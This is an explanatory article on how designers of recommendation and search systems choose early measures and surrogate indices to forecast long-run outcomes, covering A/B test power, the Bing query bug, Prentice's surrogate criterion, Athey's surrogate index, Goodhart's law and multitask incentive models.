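# Choosing short-run objectives for machine-learning systems that serve long-run goals

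## Why fast experiments need early measures

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. To train the program, its designers choose an objective function, a quantity that training makes as large as possible by adjusting the program's internal numbers. For a system that picks which videos to show, that quantity might be how accurately it predicts a user's next click.

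The owners of these systems mostly care about long-run results. A music service wants this month's listeners to be subscribers next year, and a search engine wants people to keep preferring it to a rival. Designers can't train or test a model every week against an outcome that takes a year to observe, so they choose something they can measure sooner and hope that improving it will also improve the long-run outcome. This problem arises for search engines, recommendation feeds, advertising systems and chat assistants, and it is as much a problem of statistics and economics as of engineering.

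### Training a model and accepting it

Designers choose a measure when they train a model and again when they decide whether to release it. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich recommends that training start with behaviour that engineers can observe directly and attribute to one action of the system, such as whether the user clicked a link, downloaded an app or marked a message as spam. Whether the user came back the next day is a poor first objective, because a return visit is hard to attribute to any single item shown the day before.

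The release decision usually rests on an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version of a product (the control) or a changed one (the treatment). Seasons, news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups' averages larger than chance would produce must come from the change. That difference estimates the treatment effect. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple case from Microsoft's property site, which earned a fee whenever a visitor went on to a partner site through its "Find a home" box. The team tested six designs of the box, and the winner raised revenue per user by almost 10%. Referral fees were the site's main income, so the test measured roughly what its owners wanted.

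The training objective and the release criterion often disagree. Zinkevich gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who improves a model's predictions of which apps people will install. In a live A/B test, the install rate rises but the number of daily active users falls by 5%, so her team decides not to launch. The team sees the drop only because the test also measures daily active users.

### Athey's question

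In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, Susan Athey (2019) asks which measures relate to long-term goals, can be read in the short term, and respond to interventions. She expected economists to help answer this question. Each of these requirements is easy to meet on its own. For example, annual revenue relates well to a firm's long-term goals, and the number of clicks on a button responds to almost any change in the button's size.

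Platforms need fast experiments because they run so many. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Typical tests last between three days and three months, depending on the product. In a 2019 survey covering 13 organizations, most ran for two weeks or less. The workshop participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term outcomes and that ordinary tests cannot run long enough to observe them.

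Firms run so many tests because most ideas fail. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues. They also cite a count of some 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, about 10% of which led to business changes. A firm with success rates like these finds improvements by testing many ideas, and slow tests occupy users it needs for other tests. Spotify says on its page *What is a Sample Size?* that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen in 2025. A test that kept its users for six months to see who stayed would take the place of thirteen two-week tests.

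Some systems need outcomes even sooner. Athey describes bandit algorithms, which send more users to the better-performing version while the experiment is still running. The algorithm needs outcomes from earlier users before assigning later users to a version.

### How many users a test needs

Even a measure that is available early can fail to reveal a real effect, because people differ from one another far more than a typical product change affects them. Analysts account for this noise by calculating the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect (the null hypothesis). By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. Statistical power is the probability that a test will reach significance when a real effect of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%.

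These two conventions fix the size of the test. Let σ² be the variance of the measure across users, δ the effect the team wants to be able to detect, and n the number of users in each group. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of √(2σ²/n). For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar four times in five, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors and solving for n gives

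n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

which comes to about 15.7 × σ²/δ².

Suppose that half of a service's users are still active after a month, and that a team wants to detect a change that raises this share by one percentage point. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here, and the effect is 0.01, so the formula gives 39,200 users per group. Detecting a half-point increase would take 156,800 users per group, four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. Detecting an increase of a tenth of a point would take 3.92 million per group.

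Now suppose the same change also raises the share of users who save a song in their first week from 20% to 21%. Detecting that takes about 25,000 users per group. If the effect on retention is only a tenth of a point, the early measure requires less than a hundredth as many users and gives a result three weeks sooner. Statisticians use "sensitivity" to mean how readily a measure shows a detectable effect, given its noise and the size of typical effects. This is a large part of what Athey meant by responding to interventions. Better statistics can reduce the sample needed, but not by enough to close a hundredfold gap. Spotify reports that adjusting for each user's behaviour before the experiment often removes around half the variance, which halves the sample.

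Teams that run a small test anyway risk acting on false alarms as well as missing real effects. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) criticizes a published test of two landing pages. Three of 82 visitors to the old page took the desired action, against 12 of 75 on the new one, and the publisher announced an improvement of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer estimate the test's power at about 3%. Even if a third of such ideas work, which is generous, they calculate a 63% chance that a significant result from a test this weak is a false alarm. With 80% power, the same calculation gives about 6%. The p-value alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect and doesn't account for how often such ideas succeed.

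### One criterion, with guardrails

Most tests move several measures at once, and not all in the same direction. Zinkevich imagines one version of a product with 1 million daily users and $4 million a day in revenue, and another with 2 million users and $2 million. Zinkevich suggests that a team running either version would probably refuse to switch to the other. Refusing both switches is somewhat reasonable, though it looks inconsistent, because a predicted gain may not happen and each measure covers a different risk.

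An overall evaluation criterion settles such conflicts in advance. It is the single measure, often a weighted sum, that determines whether an experiment succeeded. In Zinkevich's example, a team might add v dollars to each day's revenue for every daily active user. The two versions then tie at v = $2. If v is higher, the team should choose the version with more users, and if it is lower, the version with more revenue, whichever version it currently runs. But v has to represent the later revenue from those users, which the test does not observe. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, therefore ask for a criterion that people *believe* has a causal effect on long-term objectives, and add that it often takes several rounds of revision to get right.

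Many firms treat some concerns as limits instead of including them in the sum. Schultzberg, in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, explains that Spotify's experimenters separate success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than an acceptable amount. In Alice's case, daily active users served as a guardrail.

Guardrails also need statistical power. If a change lowers retention by half a point, the retention test above, with 39,200 users per group, will miss the loss about seven times in ten. A team that treats "no significant decline" as "no harm" would let most such changes through.

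### The bug that raised revenue at Bing

The best-known case of a misleading early measure comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its executives' main long-term goals included revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's share of searches across all search engines. During one experiment, a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. According to a 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues on Microsoft's experiments, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so a team judging the test by those two measures would have shipped the bug.

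People who did not find what they wanted rephrased their queries and searched again, which raised the query count. The bug had not affected the advertisements, so they looked more useful next to the ordinary results, and people clicked on them more. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, the Bing team split the monthly query count, the part of query share that it could measure itself, into three factors:

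queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters fix the number of users when they divide the traffic, so it can't be used to judge an A/B test. Each session contains one or more tasks, such as finding a train time or choosing a hotel, so queries per session equals the number of tasks in a session multiplied by the number of queries each task takes. More tasks per session would be good for Bing, but more queries per task means that people are working harder for the same answer. The bug raised queries per task. A fall in queries per task is also ambiguous, because people stop typing queries when they give up as well as when they find an answer.

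That left sessions per user, which the team made a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion because people who get what they came for tend to return. The team wanted revenue to grow only if sessions per user did not fall. Tasks per user would have been a better measure, but the team had no good way to tell from its logs where one task ended and the next began.

In a hypothetical example, a person visits Bing ten times a month and types two queries per visit, for a total of 20. If worse results raise that to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22. If the person later loses patience and visits only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A two-week test would probably catch the rise and miss most of the fall.

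The paper reports no long-run results from the buggy test, so the eventual loss of users is an inference. Another Bing experiment, in which a different fault gave people a very bad experience, offers some support. Three months later, the affected groups had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) adds broader evidence by comparing common search measures with expert judgements of whether past Bing experiments had been good or bad for users. Queries per user and the click rate on advertisements both matched the judgements better when a *fall* counted as good.

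In the same comparison, sessions per user had the lowest agreement with the experts of all the measures Dmitriev and Wu examined. This was because it rarely changed enough to detect, not because they doubted what it meant. How often people need to search the web is roughly constant, so more sessions on Bing means fewer on a rival, and few single changes to Bing affect which search engine people use within a couple of weeks.

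Running a test for longer does not help much either when the measure is sessions per user. The precision of an estimated percentage change depends on the measure's standard deviation divided by its mean, and then by the square root of the number of users. For most measures, a longer test gives a more precise estimate because it includes more users. But Kohavi and colleagues found in 2012 that the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the mean, as the gap between light and heavy users widened. Over 31 days, this cancelled nearly all the benefit of the extra users. To detect smaller effects, Bing had to put more users into the test each day, which left fewer for other tests.

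The click rate on ordinary web results did much better in Dmitriev and Wu's comparison because it changed readily, and usually in the direction the experts thought right. However, a click is weaker evidence of loyalty than a return visit. An analyst can combine several early measures into a forecast of the long-run outcome, called a surrogate index, provided those measures capture enough of the tested change's long-run effect.

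## When a short-run measure can stand in for a long-run outcome

Medical researchers faced the problem of slow outcomes long before web companies did. A trial of a cancer drug should ideally measure how long patients live, but that takes years and many patients, so researchers often record whether tumours shrink instead. They call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. In the 1980s many researchers accepted a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome they cared about.

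Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A surrogate has to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the final outcome, so that a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome. In symbols, let λ be the death rate at time t, x the treatment, and S(t) the history of the surrogate up to that time. Prentice's criterion is

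λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

For a surrogate such as tumour size to stand in for death, two conditions must hold. Once we know the surrogate's history, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the risk of death. The surrogate must also help to predict death, since otherwise an effect on it would not be evidence of an effect on death. Tumour size fails the first condition if the drug has life-threatening side effects, because two patients with the same tumour history then face different risks depending on which treatment they received.

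A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment can fail for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, clicks might be a fair guide to the value of faster page loading but a poor guide to the value of new headlines.

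The criterion is hard to meet even when the treatment and the surrogate are closely related. Prentice considered whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and pointed to a large heart-disease trial in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths. A more recent guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes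 the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Building a surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine them for the common case in which no single dataset holds all the necessary information. It uses two samples of people:

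| Sample | Treatment (W) | Background (X) | Early outcomes (S) | Long-run outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | known | known | known | missing |
| Observational | missing | known | known | known |

For a music service, the experimental sample might be the users in this month's two-week A/B test. The observational sample might be last year's users, whose subscriptions the service has followed for a year.

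The analyst first uses the observational sample to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from early outcomes and background, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This can be a simple regression or a flexible machine-learning model. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the experiment to get each person's predicted outcome, called the surrogate index. Finally, the analyst subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. If assignment was completely random, this difference is the estimated long-run effect. If the chance of treatment depended on background, the analyst reweights the averages to correct for it.

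With a linear model the calculation is short. Suppose last year's data give

months subscribed = 5 + 0.1 × songs saved + 0.3 × days active

where the service counts saved songs and active days over a user's first two weeks. In a test, a new home screen raises saved songs by 0.5 per user and active days by 0.2. The forecast effect is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11 months per user, or 110 months of subscription for every thousand users. Another design raises saved songs by 1 but lowers active days by 0.4. Its forecast is 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02 months, so the index counts against it even though people save more songs.

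The regression coefficients serve as the weights in an overall evaluation criterion, so managers can estimate from the data how many saved songs are worth one active day instead of having to negotiate it.

The index can also give a more precise estimate of an effect than the outcome it predicts. Whether someone stays subscribed for a year depends partly on events after the first two weeks, such as losing a job or joining a family plan. These events add noise to the actual outcome but not to the prediction. If the early measures explain a fifth of the variance in the outcome, the index has a fifth of the variance, so detecting the same effect takes a fifth as many users. Athey and colleagues prove that, with a large enough observational sample, predicted outcomes give a more precise estimate than actual ones, provided the whole effect passes through the early measures.

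### The three assumptions

Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the change, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early outcomes. P indicates whether a person belongs to the experimental sample (E) or the observational one (O). The target is the average effect in the experiment, τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | P = E]. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Three assumptions make the surrogate index equal to this target on average.

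*Unconfoundedness* means that W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Among people with the same background, those who got the change would have done as well without it as those who did not get it. Random assignment guarantees this. The assumption fails if users choose whether to switch a feature on, because keen users are more likely to try it.

*Surrogacy* requires that, in the experimental sample (P = E), the treatment W is independent of the long-run outcome Y given the early measures S and background variables X, or W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. This is Prentice's criterion with background variables added. It fails if part of the treatment's effect on the outcome does not go through the early measures. For example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that test scores do not fully capture. It also fails if an unrecorded variable affects both the early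 measures and the outcome.

*Comparability* (P ⊥ Y | S, X) means that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same long-run prospects in both samples. Athey and colleagues illustrate a failure with advertising. In past data from informative advertisements, people who click are often interested in the product and go on to buy it. A clickbait advertisement draws clicks from people with no such interest, so the old relationship between clicks and purchases no longer holds. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people misled by clickbait tend to leave quickly. The observational sample also has to contain people similar to everyone in the experiment, or the model has to extrapolate to combinations of early outcomes and background that are missing from its data.

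The assumptions enter one at a time. For a person in group w, the expected outcome is an average over the early outcomes that people in that group have:

E[Y | W = w, X, P = E] = E[ E[Y | S, W = w, X, P = E] | W = w, X, P = E ]

Surrogacy lets the analyst drop W from the inner expectation. Comparability lets them replace P = E with P = O in that expectation, which turns it into μ(S, X), the model fitted to past data. Unconfoundedness then makes the difference between w = 1 and w = 0 a causal effect.

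A direct check of surrogacy would compare the long-run outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same early outcomes and background. This is impossible here because nobody in the two samples has both a recorded treatment and a recorded long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove the stronger result that the three independence assumptions together have no testable implications in these data. Adding more users of the same kind would not change this. The analyst needs either a completed long-run experiment or a convincing argument about how the treatment works.

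### The surrogate paradox

When the assumptions fail, the forecast can have the wrong sign. Suppose a change to a news feed adds 2 clicks per user, and in past data each extra click is associated with 0.5 more units of long-run value. The forecast is 2 × 0.5 = +1. But much of that association exists because people who like the service both click more and stay longer, and an extra click itself adds only 0.1 units. The change also annoys people in a way that doesn't show up in clicks, which lowers long-run value by 0.4 units. The true effect is 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2.

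The forecast is too high by 1.2 units, 0.8 from confounding and 0.4 from the direct harm. In this example, neither alone would reverse the sign. The true effect would be +0.2 with only the confounding and +0.6 with only the direct harm. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The treatment raises a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome worse.

Random assignment does not prevent this, because it makes only the estimate of 2 extra clicks sound. The 0.5 comes from comparing people who chose for themselves how much to click. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker standard than Prentice's, from Chen and colleagues (2007), which requires only the right sign. A surrogate is "consistent" if the treatment's effect on the surrogate, multiplied by the surrogate's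 causal effect on the outcome, has the same sign as the treatment's true effect on the outcome. Clicks fail here, since 2 × 0.1 is positive and the treatment's true effect is negative. A team could not discover this from the two samples, because it would need to know the causal value of a click.

The Bing bug was probably a similar case. People who rely on a search engine presumably enter more queries than people who rarely use it, so query counts could easily have been correlated with loyalty in past data. But the extra queries caused by the bug came from failed searches.

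### How large the error can be

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error that each failure causes. Take an experiment that treats a random share ρ of its users, and let ρ(S, X) be the probability that a person with given early outcomes and background belongs to the treatment group. Let D(S, X) be the difference in average long-run outcome between treated and untreated people who look the same on S and X. Under surrogacy D is zero. If surrogacy fails and the other assumptions hold, then

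true effect − estimate = E[ D(S, X) × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) ] / (ρ(1 − ρ))

The error is small if D is small, or if the early outcomes almost perfectly predict who got the treatment. Most A/B tests are far from meeting the second condition, because a typical product change shifts early behaviour so little that nobody could guess a user's group from it. Then ρ(S, X) is close to ρ for everyone, the fraction is close to one, and almost all of the leftover difference becomes error.

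For comparability, let G(S, X) be the gap between the average outcome in the experimental sample and the model's prediction, for people with the same S and X. If only comparability fails, then

true effect − estimate = E[ G(S, X) × (ρ(S, X) − ρ) ] / (ρ(1 − ρ))

If a change barely moves the early measures, this error is small in absolute terms, although it can still be large compared with the effect. The formula also implies that a gap between prediction and outcome adds no error to the estimated effect if it is the same for everyone. For example, if everyone in the experiment will stay subscribed for one month less than the model predicts, the month cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. The error comes from gaps that vary with the early outcomes, as when an extra click now predicts a smaller increase in subscription time than it used to.

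These formulas help an analyst who can put a limit on the failure. If D always lies between −c and c, the true effect is within c of the estimate. Without such a limit, and with an outcome that can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. Even then, the estimate is still the causal effect of the change on the index, a weighted summary of early outcomes, but it may not be the effect on the long-run outcome.

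### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial had assigned people to the programme or to a control group, and researchers had followed their employment and earnings for nine years, or 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues could therefore hide the long-run results, forecast them, and compare the forecast with the actual results.

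Athey and colleagues used Riverside county as the experimental sample, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its long-run outcomes. For the observational sample, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and removed their treatment assignments. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The main outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters, which the Riverside programme had raised by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

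The figures below compare the employment forecasts with a simpler approach, which uses the average effect so far as the estimate of the long-run effect. All figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
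| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters the simple average was nearly twice the true effect. The surrogate index gave 6.1 points, because it used data from the other three sites on how early employment relates to later employment. For earnings, the index at six quarters gave $239 per quarter, against a true effect of $249 and a simple average of $327. Athey and colleagues report that the index reduced standard errors by 35%. The employment estimates show a larger reduction, with a standard error half that of the direct estimate.

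These standard errors measure only sampling noise, not bias from a failed assumption. With three quarters of data, the index would have given 4.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, which looks precise but is a third too low. An analyst at the time would have had no long-run results to show that three quarters were too few and six were enough. The test also somewhat favoured the method, since the six early quarters are a sixth of the 36-quarter average they predict.

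Because the full data exist, Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions. They tested surrogacy by checking whether treatment in the Riverside data still predicted long-run employment among people with the same early outcomes and background. With one quarter's surrogate data, treatment still predicted a difference of 5.2 points. With six quarters' data, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the range of chance. Surrogacy therefore seems to hold roughly from about the fifth quarter on.

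The comparability assumption held up less well. People in Riverside had long-run employment 1.1 points lower than similar people at other sites with the same early outcomes over six quarters, a gap about three standard errors from zero. The sites had run different programmes: Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the others put more weight on training. The forecast may still have been accurate because a uniform gap between sites cancels out when treatment is compared with control. But the check estimated only a uniform gap, and did not establish whether early employment was more strongly linked to long-run employment at some sites than at others.

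The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates but no surrogacy assumption, the data are consistent with any employment effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several past studies. New forecasts could then use indices with a track record, and the GAIN test would be one entry in the library.

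### When a hidden factor affects both measures

The index does badly in a second job-training experiment, on Job Corps, an American programme for disadvantaged young people. Time spent in training lowers participants' earnings at first. If a trained and an untrained person have the same early earnings, the trained person is probably more able, having earned that much despite the hours in class, and will probably earn more later. Treatment then predicts the long-run outcome even among people with equal surrogates, so surrogacy fails. Comparability can fail for the same reason, since people with the same early earnings may differ in average ability between the two samples. Evidence from the music service Pandora suggests that confounding is a problem for online platforms too.

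Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, extend the method to cases with a hidden confounder U, such as ability. The extension needs two indirect measures of U. One of them, which can be called V, must be available in both samples. The other, Z, is needed only in the observational sample. Instead of predicting Y from S and X alone, the analyst looks for a function h that satisfies

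E[Y | Z, S, X, P = O] = E[h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X, P = O]

and then averages h over the treatment and control groups as before. V is a noisy reading of ability, so adding it to an ordinary regression would correct for only part of the confounding. Z provides a second reading, from which the analyst can work out how far to adjust for the noise in V.

The extension replaces the old surrogacy and comparability assumptions with a longer list:

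- Given U and background, V must be unrelated to the treatment, the surrogates and Z.
- Given U, the surrogates and background, Z must be unrelated to the long-run outcome.
- Both indirect measures must vary enough with U to reveal its influence, and a suitable function h must exist.
- The relationship of Y to S, X and U, and that of V to X and U, must be the same in both samples.
- The treatment must still have no effect that bypasses the surrogates.

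The last condition means that the method can deal with the confounding in the click example but not with the direct harm.

To test the method, Hung and Chen randomly split the data from the Job Corps experiment into two samples, then hid the long-run outcome in one and the treatment in the other. The random split makes the samples comparable by design. The surrogates were earnings and employment in years two and three, and the outcome was weekly earnings in year four. They used a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was the person's first language as indirect measures of ability.

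The direct experimental estimate was a gain of $15.30 a week. The standard surrogate index gave $7.05, and adding the two indirect measures as ordinary background variables raised that only to $7.30. The proximal index gave $16.43. The pattern for weeks employed was similar. The standard index captured less than half of the effect even though its surrogates were about as close to the outcome as early measures usually get. They were up to three years old and came from the same people's earnings and employment records.

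The proximal estimate's standard error was $7.92, though, compared with $5.49 for the direct experiment. Its margin of error easily includes the standard index's $7.05, so the close match to the truth could be partly luck. The choice of indirect measures is also disputable, because employers may pay more for the certificate itself, regardless of the holder's ability. The certificate would then be related to early earnings in a way that violates the method's assumptions.

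### Changes that stay on

After job training ends, any later effects have to come through what people learned and earned. A new ranking algorithm, however, usually stays in place after the test and continues to affect users every time they open the product. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023) argue in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for such a change, because early measures cannot capture effects that have not yet begun.

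Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, express the difference in symbols. Suppose a test ends at time T_E and the team cares about the outcome at a later time T. A team that plans to launch the change for good wants to know

E[Y_T(on until T) − Y_T(always off)]

The surrogate index estimates

E[Y_T(on until T_E, then off) − Y_T(always off)]

which is the lasting effect of a change that the team removes when the test ends. The model behind the index comes from past users, none of whom had the new algorithm, so it can only predict how people with a certain early history will behave under the old one.

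The gap between the forecast and the true long-run effect can be very large. Suppose a ranking change adds 10 minutes of listening in every week it is on, and half of any extra listening carries over into the next week as habit. The total effect is 10 minutes in the first week, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and it levels off at 20. A two-week test measures an effect of 15 minutes in its second week. A model that has correctly learned the carry-over from past data predicts that these 15 minutes will halve every week. Its forecast for week 12 is about one second, but the true effect is about 20 minutes. If the change instead did a little harm each week, the forecast would miss most of the harm.

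Prentice noted that deaths in the first two years of a medical trial can stand in for overall deaths only if the treatment does not affect death rates after that. This is hard to believe of a drug that patients keep taking.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, and the results suggest that the problem is common. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, the same coefficients would link early to later treatment effects and early to later averages in the control group. The two sets of coefficients differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00002). The test cannot show which of the two assumptions failed, and it used group averages, whereas the surrogate index uses data on individual users. Hartog and colleagues name continued exposure as one way that surrogacy fails,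 and their own method learns from past experiments instead.

One remedy is to use the experiment itself to learn how users change over time. Tran and colleagues estimate how a user's recorded state in one period, such as recent activity, leads to the next period's state, with and without the tested change. They then project both paths beyond the end of the test. This method doesn't require surrogacy or a separate observational sample, but the recorded state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the future, and the difference between the two paths has to follow the same rules after the test as during it.

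Huang and colleagues tried a related method on two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social network, each with more than a million users. They used only the early part of each experiment to forecast the effect in the later part. On average, their forecasts had 59.8% less bias than two simple alternatives, one of which assumed that the effect stays constant. A method of this kind can account for a habit that builds up steadily during the test, but it cannot predict a change in behaviour that starts only afterwards, such as users getting bored with a feature that was still new when the test ended.

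## What happens when people and algorithms optimize a measure

A measure can forecast a long-run outcome well until a team starts working to raise it. A participant in the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example. In a service's past experiments, changes that raised engagement after seven days also tended to raise it after 60 days. A team with a target for seven-day engagement could send every user a notification every seven days.

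Suppose that in the past experiments, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra half point on day 60. The notifications raise day-7 activity by 4 points, so the forecast for day 60 is a gain of 2 points. But the earlier changes had made the product more useful, which brings people back on any day, whereas a notification mostly brings people back on the day it arrives. The notifications arrive every seventh day, starting on day 7, so none is due on day 60, and the true effect may be close to zero. It is negative if enough people get annoyed and turn notifications off.

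The surrogate index's comparability assumption has failed, because users who are active on day 7 no longer have the same prospects as such users had before. This can happen by accident, as in the surrogate paradox, but a target makes it more likely because the team looks for the easiest way to move the measure.

Workshop participants generally agreed that surrogate indices, like Prentice's medical surrogates, work well only within one class of experiments. An index learned from notification tests can also go out of date as the tests change. At least one participant thought a broader criterion could carry over between classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by asking which experiments affect users through the same mechanisms.

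### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to steer their economies using statistical relationships from past data. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described a British example in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Economists had estimated how much money people and firms wanted to hold at different incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable in 1960s data. The Bank hoped to use it to control money growth by setting interest rates. After a 1971 reform let banks compete more freely for deposits and loans, the money supply grew much faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the broader wording that is now common: "when a measure becomes a target,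 it ceases to be a good measure".

In 1976 Robert Lucas made a related argument about the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Economists estimated the models' coefficients from past behaviour and kept them fixed while varying the policy. But that behaviour depended partly on the policies people expected. For example, unemployment had often been low in years of high inflation, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, however, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

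The Lucas critique applies when a platform's users or suppliers react to its objective. If publishers learn that a news feed ranks stories by clicks, they will write different headlines, and last year's relationship between clicks and loyalty will no longer hold for this year's stories. To estimate how much harm to expect from a particular measure, economists use models of how a person responds to a reward, since neither Goodhart's law nor the Lucas critique quantifies that harm.

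### Effort moves to the measured task

In principal-agent models, a principal, such as an employer, wants work done and an agent does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They used the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests measure.

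Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which the tests do not measure. Teachers do some of both without a bonus. If the test scores contain no noise, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort on thinking skills rises with effort on each task. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from thinking skills. The best bonus is therefore the value of the extra basic teaching minus the value of the thinking-skills teaching it displaces.

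If a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 and teachers cut their effort on thinking skills by half a unit for each unit they add on basic skills, the best bonus is 0.5. If they cut it by a full unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1. If teachers dislike risk, noise in the scores brings the best bonus closer to zero.

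Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care and courtesy, and the job is worth nothing without some care. The contractor's cost depends only on total attention, and the contractor will willingly supply a certain amount of it for a fixed fee. Under a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all of the contractor's attention to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed fee even if the contractor does not mind risk. The switch is sudden because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that attention to one task is a perfect substitute for attention to the other. In the teaching example, effort can shift gradually.

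Firms have often had this kind of trouble with incentives. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, recounts that Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profit from the repairs customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its repair business in the state. Gibbons also cites a windshield-installation firm whose output rose when it switched from salaries to pay per piece. The job was narrow and easy to monitor, so workers had few unmeasured tasks to neglect.

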